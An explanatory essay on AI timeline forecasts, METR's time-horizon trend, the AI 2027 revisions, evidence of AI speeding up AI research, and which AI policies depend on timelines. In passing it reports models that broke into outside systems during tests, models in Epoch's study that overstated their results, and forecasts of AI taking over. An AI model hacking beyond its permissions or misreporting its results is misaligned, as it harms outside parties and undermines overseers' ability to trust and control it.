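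The 67 computer scientists in a 1972 survey were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. No computer had met that standard by 2022, so the first two groups were too early.

This history is weak evidence about present forecasts. About 70% of the predictions in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from three groups of people, so a chart with dozens of early misses contains far fewer independent mistakes. After about 1973, few experts saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s, which produced Strategic Computing, was mainly about expert systems for narrow jobs.

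### Too slow on mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters about scores on standard AI tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

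| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems: 12.7% by June 2022, 52% by June 2025 | 2021 | 50.3% in June 2022 |
| Best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects: 57.1% by June 2022 | 2021 | 67.5% |
| Best score at recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the software: 70.4% by June 2022 | 2021 | 66.6% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025 |
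| AI able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems: even chance by about 2050 | 2023 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

In June 2022, a Google model already scored within two points of the MATH result that the forecasters had expected for 2025. The forecasters had little evidence to go on, because the test was five months old when they made their predictions and the best system solved about 7% of the problems. They did not, however, underestimate progress on the test with altered images.

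The last row needs a qualification because Anthropic's model, Claude, did not work on the Riemann hypothesis alone. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, guided the early work before Claude outpaced him. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December Anthropic also posted a solution, found by one of its models, to the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. Even if only that second result counts, the researchers' estimate was more than 20 years too late.

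Expert forecasts can also change sharply within a year. In Grace's 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047.

### Too early on cars, code and jobs

In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla started a small service in one city in 2025. The technology was less delayed than these missed deadlines suggest. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The companies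 had forecast that a car able to drive itself in one suburb would soon be available everywhere.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the claim came roughly true there, but later than he said. Nobody has shown anything like 90% for software in general. He did not specify whose code he meant, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

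Claims about jobs are harder still to judge. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Profit figures that McKinsey published in 2026 suggest this was too early for most companies. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong until 2030.

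### A date OpenAI met

In October 2025, Altman forecast two dates for OpenAI: September 2026 for an AI that could help with research as an intern would, and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

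OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, and its later figures leave room to dispute whether it met the goal. In October its agents finished, without human help, 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent that fails at most one-day jobs when left alone is unlikely to finish most three-day ones. But human interns need help too, and OpenAI's definition allows for it. By that definition the forecast was accurate, and it was more specific than most company promises. But it looked only 11 months ahead, at a product whose budget OpenAI controlled.

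### How a trend forecast works

Many recent AI timelines are based on extending a measured trend rather than on experts' estimates of dates. The most influential trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

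p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and β at 1, a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. It does not mean that the model works for four hours or can replace a person for half a day.

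The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon doubled about every six months. Extending the trend from o1 at the seven-month doubling time that METR had published for 2019 to 2024 would have given a forecast of less than three hours for February 2026. The actual doubling time over those 14 months was a little over three months.

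Small changes in the doubling time move the forecast by years. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a steady trend reaches these levels at these dates:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The trend can speed up. If AI helps design the next AI, each doubling takes less time than the last. Beyond a certain length, longer tasks may also require few new skills, since someone who can manage a three-month project probably has most of the skills for a six-month one.

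AI progress can also slow down. Each gain so far has needed more computing power and more researchers, and companies can't increase their spending at the same rate forever. Training may also work less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. A curve fitted to past progress can't show whether progress will slow, just as early printer sales couldn't show how large that market would become.

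Tests of AI capability also become less useful as models improve. By 2026 METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so its estimates became less precise. The full title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

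### One forecast through its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind it.

Many readers took 2027 as the group's central estimate, but it was only the most likely single year, according to a note added that November. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12%, 2030 8% and all later years 45%, the most likely year is 2027, but the median, the year by which the total chance passes one half, is 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the group's other forecasters expected.

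AI progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The scenario had the best AI solving 85% of problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the summer of 2025. As the forum commenter tdko pointed out, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% late that August, so AI had made about half the predicted gain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised their estimate to about 75%.

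Around the end of 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. It forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. The dates were later mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up AI research only modestly until it could do all the programming.

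AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons:

1. METR had revised its method, and the new version showed a faster trend.
2. Three newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued that trend.
3. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
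4. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This horizon was for 80% success, not 50%.

The first three reasons are about data, though they overlap, and the fourth is a judgment about a threshold that nobody can measure. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how much the faster trend and the changed threshold each contribute. Starting from 12 hours, and ignoring the difference between 50% and 80% success, reaching a three-year horizon takes about nine doublings, or 49 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 7.4 doublings, or 30 months at four months each. The gap of about 20 months is close to the roughly 18 months that Kokotajlo's median moved. The faster trend accounts for most of the gap, but changing the threshold alone would have moved the date by six to nine months.

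In August 2026 the group switched its main method to extrapolating how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies, partly because nobody could say what horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder. Its forecast dates barely changed. Kokotajlo then put the chance that AI would replace all human researchers at an AI company before 2029 at 50%.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

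The next revision came less than three months later, after METR published a study of Anthropic. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

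The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

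The study surprised several careful forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Anthropic had also been cautious, putting the effect of AI at "not yet" a factor of two in its public risk report in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from a figure in the private version. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

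Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. By this measure, AI progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whose pace they had thought too fast. They forecast that AI able to replace all human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They offered only preliminary explanations for why their model had been too slow.

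The extrapolations mostly land between early 2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. They draw on its benchmark scores, its employees' reports of their own productivity or its chart of automated tasks. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the redacted evidence is weaker than METR believes, these extrapolations will all be wrong together.

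*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against reading so much into the study, which Tadepalli had at first largely accepted. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model of AI research, doubling that power relative to its trend would by itself multiply the pace of progress by about 1.24.

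Tadepalli also doubts the productivity reports. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that with a sevenfold gain, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates that this implies a gain of about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.1 times for overall progress. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, citing its sample size and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

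These are serious objections to the 80% figure, but they do less to weaken the finding that progress sped up, whatever the cause. OpenAI's answers come from a different company, which may be at a different stage.

In a November follow-up on what it called the "jagged frontier", OpenAI reported fast but uneven progress. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, EconoTimes reports. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over.

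*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested something closer to invention by asking models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

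These findings fit together if AI is speeding up the parts of research that have a clear measure of success but helping much less with choosing what to try. The main disagreement about 2027 is whether the difficulty of choosing what to try holds back the parts that AI speeds up. If researchers' judgment is the bottleneck, faster coding and monitoring will bring smaller and smaller gains. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

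### Ability and use

AI has spread through the economy much more slowly than its test scores have risen. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, no more than the year before.

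In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Most of that comes from spending on AI rather than from using it. He calls the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

Sales of AI have grown far faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

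Someone who correctly forecast AI's test scores in 2023, but assumed businesses would adopt AI as fast as its scores rose, would have been badly wrong about adoption in 2026, as with 3D printing. But slow adoption by businesses is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve. The people whose use of AI matters most for that are a few thousand researchers at the companies that build it. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

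### The spread of opinion in late 2026

Forecasters now differ by more than a decade, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all human researchers at an AI company | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
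| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away or more. Fast progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, has moved further. In 2021 he gave AI about an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to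 12 months.

Erdil, an AI researcher, gave his estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published later that month. They are closer to the others than his 2040 median suggests. He gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, which is high by historical standards but compatible with a long wait if the explosion does not come.

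In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between imminent superintelligence and business as usual. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think people and organizations will set the pace of its effects, and they see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Their view fits the adoption figures and METR's new tests well, but they give no date, so it will be harder to score than the forecasts they criticize.

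Tadepalli points to a gap in the shortest timelines. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that has mastered AI research to match experts in nearly everything else soon afterwards. METR's study covers only AI research, so it provides no evidence on that step. An AI company can run thousands of experiments on its own computers in a day, but a drug trial or a new factory takes months or years. AI may need data from many such slow activities to become expert in them.

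## Which AI policies rest on a timeline, and whether the old cases apply

The earlier bets had target dates. DARPA planned for machine intelligence by 1993, the Army for its first networked battalion by 2010, and Congress for 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2022. None of the six AI policies below gives a year by which AI will reach a given ability. Their only dates are for reports, audits and meetings. Some of them still make sense only if advanced AI arrives within a certain period, but readers have to infer that period from what the policy would cost and do.

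### A race without a date

The boldest of the six is a proposal in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that at least match people "across all cognitive domains" and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different standards, since an AI that equals an ordinary accountant, nurse and lawyer might need years more to surpass the best in each profession.

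The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating" for the equipment they need. DX is the government's highest priority rating for defense orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before others. If an AI company with the rating and a radar manufacturer without it need the same chips, the AI company gets them first.

The program's value depends heavily on when AGI would arrive without it, and the Commission gave no date. Suppose Congress founded the program in 2027 and it needed two years to sign contracts and build anything. If private companies reach AGI in 2028, the program will have added almost nothing. If AGI would otherwise arrive in the early 2030s, the program might bring it forward or affect which country gets it first. If AGI takes until 2050, the government will have bought several generations of chips that are obsolete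 by then. Very short AI timelines therefore weaken the case for the program, even though they seem to strengthen it.

The proposal also assumes that China might get there first. The Commission's own findings gave this limited support. It judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and that China was having "mixed success". The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist who opposes the race, called the evidence "threadbare". In 2025 the Commission also pressed for a large quantum technology initiative, using similar reasoning about the advantages of leading (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025).

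Since 2022 the Commerce Department has used export controls to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules set limits by chip performance and contain no AGI date, but they are most useful if the decisive advances need huge numbers of advanced chips and come before China can make its own.

If those advances come very soon, the chips already in Chinese data centers will matter more than any new rule. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company broke no trade laws. The Commission warned in 2024 that Chinese users could also use advanced computing abroad through the cloud. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026.

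If the advances come late, Chinese companies will have had time to build their own chip industry, and the controls will have given them a strong reason to do it. If AGI never comes, most of the value of AI will lie in ordinary use, which takes less computing power than training the best models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models, which anyone can download, could let Chinese factories use AI without the best chips and produce data that improves the next systems. On this account, even successful controls on training might not stop China from gaining an advantage in industry.

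### Power for data centers

Federal support for data centers rests mainly on a forecast of AI adoption. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made 103 recommendations, and infrastructure was one of its three pillars. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes the plan as a set of near-term goals rather than "vague future modelling". In September 2026, President Trump also backed rapid data center construction despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

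This policy mostly relies on AI capabilities that already exist, since people use enough AI today to fill data centers. But officials must assume that demand will keep growing for as long as the new power plants run. Chips go out of date in a few years, while a gas plant can operate for 30. If a utility spends $3 billion on a plant and the data center it serves closes after six years, about $2.4 billion of the cost remains to be recovered over the other 24. Depending on the contract, either the AI company or the utility's other customers pay it.

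If AI improves faster than expected, a shortage of power could hold American companies back. If AI stalls, some of the power plants will still have other customers, so the loss would be smaller than for specialized chips.

### Policies that start from today's AI

In the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The original bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final act calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but Lawfare reports that its senior defense officials must still forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing and plan for systems such as AGI. The advocacy group ARI, which counts the provision as a win, says the committee's job includes AGI "trajectories and timelines".

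The FY2026 NDAA assumes no date for AGI and asks the Pentagon to estimate one. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, a summary in AGORA's database of AI laws, the committee had to be set up by April 1, 2026, meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. If AGI does not arrive until 2045, the committee will have wasted some staff time. In November, after METR published its study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace all human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027. If that forecast is right, Congress will have less than a year to act on the report.

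The Pentagon is buying AI that already works. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists agreements from May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. That decision depends on commanders finding the systems useful, not on a forecast of AGI.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also responds to what AI can already do. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties. The phrase "super intelligence" in its title is not a forecast either.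 *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies the same day to use the term for all AI.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's deadlines, the first of which is December 31. By then each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold the first board review. No deadline depends on how capable the models become, and the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. If AI improves slowly, the companies will still have auditors for problems that exist now. If it improves very quickly, they could release much stronger models before any audit is complete.

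The British government makes the strongest assumption about capability. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives no year or probability. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four points: AI that does what people want and that they can stop, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

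If self-improving AI arrives in the first half of 2027, the compact will probably come too late. If it arrives in the 2030s or never, most of the four points would still be worth having, though negotiators in 2027 might write rules for the wrong kind of system. Britain's spending depends even less on the date. The latest budget adds £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-based cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

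### Are the old bets a fair reference class?

Only the AGI program, the chip controls and the support for power plants are technology bets in any strong sense. All three lose value if AI takes much longer than their backers expect. The Pentagon committee, the accord and the British call are precautions, and they fall short if AI comes sooner than expected. Strategic Computing and Future Combat Systems are poor guides to precautions, because nobody would have suffered if the robot scout had arrived early.

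Critics of the comparison have a good case even for the three bets, partly because DARPA and the Army paid for their own programs, while private companies carry most of the cost of AI. Investors have reason to check a forecast before they put their own money behind it. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites observers who rank the surge in AI investment among the largest that any technology has driven.

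Private investors can be wrong together, as they were about expert systems in the 1980s and 3D printer companies in 2014. Their spending also protects taxpayers only while it stays private. The same briefing discusses proposals for the government to take stakes in AI companies, and the Commission's multiyear contracts would have made the government a large customer. Private money lowers the public cost of a mistaken date, but it is weaker evidence that the date is right.

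AI products also already work and sell, whereas the United States had produced no commercial cellulosic fuel when Congress wrote the mandate. This is a strong reason to trust forecasts about products similar to today's. But 3D printing also worked and sold, and forecasters still greatly overestimated how far it would spread. Readiness also depends on the use. A system proven at writing software can be at readiness level 9 for that job, but no one has demonstrated even a prototype that meets the Commission's definition of AGI.

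Another difference is that outsiders can measure AI progress every few months. The Army's Future Combat Systems program was about as far from its first battalion in December 2007 as it had been in 2003. Kokotajlo's dates for AI that automates programming moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, but a date that sometimes moves closer is a better sign for a forecast than one that keeps receding. Even frequent measurements can show progress on the parts without showing that the whole works. The Army's readiness ratings improved while its network remained unproven, and AI tests still best cover tasks with checkable answers.

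AI may speed up its own development, and this is the hardest difference from the old cases to dismiss. A 3D printer can make some of its own parts, but it cannot design a better printer. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already contributing to faster progress, though researchers dispute how much. If the effect is large, the old record is dangerously misleading, because planners who learned from it to expect delays would be unprepared when AI arrived early.

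The first argument for the comparison concerns who supplies the forecasts. Before his November announcement, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and planned to call OpenAI's. All three companies sell AI and benefit when governments think it is about to become very powerful. DARPA was in a similar position when it asked its grantees for dates. Burnham had a better check, because he also took advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and sells nothing. A company that warns of losing control of its own products also invites regulation, so its motives are mixed. Forecasters with no product to sell underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so discounting the companies' dates entirely would have been a mistake.

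Rivalry is the closest parallel between the old cases and current AI policy. Fear of Japan helped pay for Strategic Computing, and the AI Action Plan starts from the view that America is in a race for "global dominance". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing along other lines, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. An American program to win a race to AGI could therefore be pursuing a goal that China ranks lower.

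China's progress is far more real than Japan's was. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the best in performance. But it also found that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities its developers extracted from American models. This weakens the case for a crash program. If Chinese developers can copy American advances about eight months after they appear, then bringing AGI forward by two years also brings the Chinese version forward by two years, and the lead stays at eight months. That lead could still matter a great deal if AI were rapidly improving itself, so the two sides' disagreement about self-improvement affects this argument too.

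The gap between AI's test scores and its use also supports the comparison with the old cases, mostly for power plants. A utility needs to know how much electricity customers will buy, and the slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses has shown that test scores are a poor guide to that.

On balance, the old cases are a fair guide to how governments commit to a technology but a poor guide to when AI will arrive. They are good reason to ask who supplied a date, whether a rival is pursuing the same goal, and who bears the loss if the date is wrong. But four cases that researchers chose partly because they disappointed can't justify adding ten years to an AI timeline. Of the six policies, the Commission's program most resembles the old cases. Its sponsor fears a rival, its definition would be hard to test, and its benefits depend on the technology arriving on time.

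### Two costs of error

A government can pay for a capability that comes late or be unprepared for one that comes early. The table gives a judgment for each policy, with "early" meaning within about two years.

| Policy | If AGI comes early | If it comes after 2040, or never | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI program | Companies probably get there first | Public money buys obsolete equipment, and other orders wait | Paying for late AI |
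| Chip controls | Past leaks matter more than new rules | China has time to make its own chips | Being unprepared |
| Power for data centers | Shortages slow American companies | Customers may pay for idle plants | Paying for late AI, unless companies bear the cost |
| Pentagon committee | The plan may come too late to use | Some staff time | Being unprepared |
| White House accord | Stronger models appear before audits finish | Audit costs, with benefits for current models | Being unprepared |
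| British call | The agreement may come after the event | Diplomatic effort and possibly outdated rules | Being unprepared |

Chip controls are the hardest of these policies to decide. Lifting them just before a decisive advance would be very hard to undo, whereas keeping them for an extra decade costs sales and encourages a competitor. Someone who thinks AI's value will come mainly from factories could reasonably favor lifting them.

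Arithmetic can show when a timeline matters. Suppose a measure costs C whatever happens and averts a loss of L if AI comes early, and p is the chance that it does. The measure is worth its cost if p × L > C, or p > C/L. A planning committee that costs $5 million and would avert $1 billion of losses is worth its cost if the chance of early AI is above 0.5%. For a $150 billion program that would avert $500 billion, the chance must be above 30%.

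In August, before METR's study led his group to shorten its forecast, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would replace all human researchers at an AI company before 2029. In November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. These are different events, but both numbers are far above 0.5%, so the two forecasters could agree on the committee without settling their disagreement. The numbers, however, fall on opposite sides of 30%. All the costs and losses here are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to estimate.

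The calculation also overstates the value of the AGI program. It assumes that the program averts the loss whenever AGI comes early, but a program that needs two years to get going would help least in that case. The relevant p is the chance that AGI arrives late enough for the program to affect it and soon enough for the spending to matter. Someone who gives a 50% chance of AGI before 2029 and a 25% chance of AGI in the following six years should value the program less than someone who gives 20% and 40%.

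If AI arrives later than a government prepared for, the government usually loses only the money it spent and whatever that spending displaced, while the loss from being unprepared has no obvious ceiling. This is a good reason to lean towards preparation, but it can justify almost any measure, because anyone can assume a large enough loss. Supporters of an AGI race do this when they describe the consequences of losing to China, and some advocates of strict AI rules do it when they describe human extinction. It is better to ask how much of the loss a particular measure would avert.

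An AGI program also differs from a precaution because it could cause the early arrival it is meant to prepare for. Operation Warp Speed did not have this problem because an earlier vaccine was better. Building AI faster could leave less time to make it safe. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, a program that succeeded two years ahead of schedule might do more harm than one that never succeeded.

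## Safeguards for policy that depends on AI timelines

Governments cannot know when advanced AI will arrive, but they can limit the harm from getting the date wrong. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed or tried seven ways to do this. Most have some track record outside AI, and people with a stake in the outcome can get around every one of them.

### Planning for a range of dates

A government can plan for the full range of dates in an AI forecast instead of choosing one year. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts when AI will double the pace of scientific progress and be able to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is from 3 to 100 years ahead. He argues that a narrow range is unreasonable because well-informed experts still disagree widely and most of them give broad ranges.

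Ord uses one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, which Kokotajlo has since moved earlier, to show how much a single date leaves out. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of such AI by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and there was a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. The forecast gave a 28% chance to the current presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. Officials who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

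A government using this approach would check each policy against every period in which transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving. Slow projects can still keep most of their expected value. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to training safety researchers. Plans for transformative AI that arrives late should also depend less on present conditions. By 2035 the United States may have different leaders and different leading AI companies, and China may have used 13 years of export controls to build its own chip industry.

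The vaccine forecasts of 2020 show why a range helps, because one panel's 80% range included the approval date that its central estimate missed.

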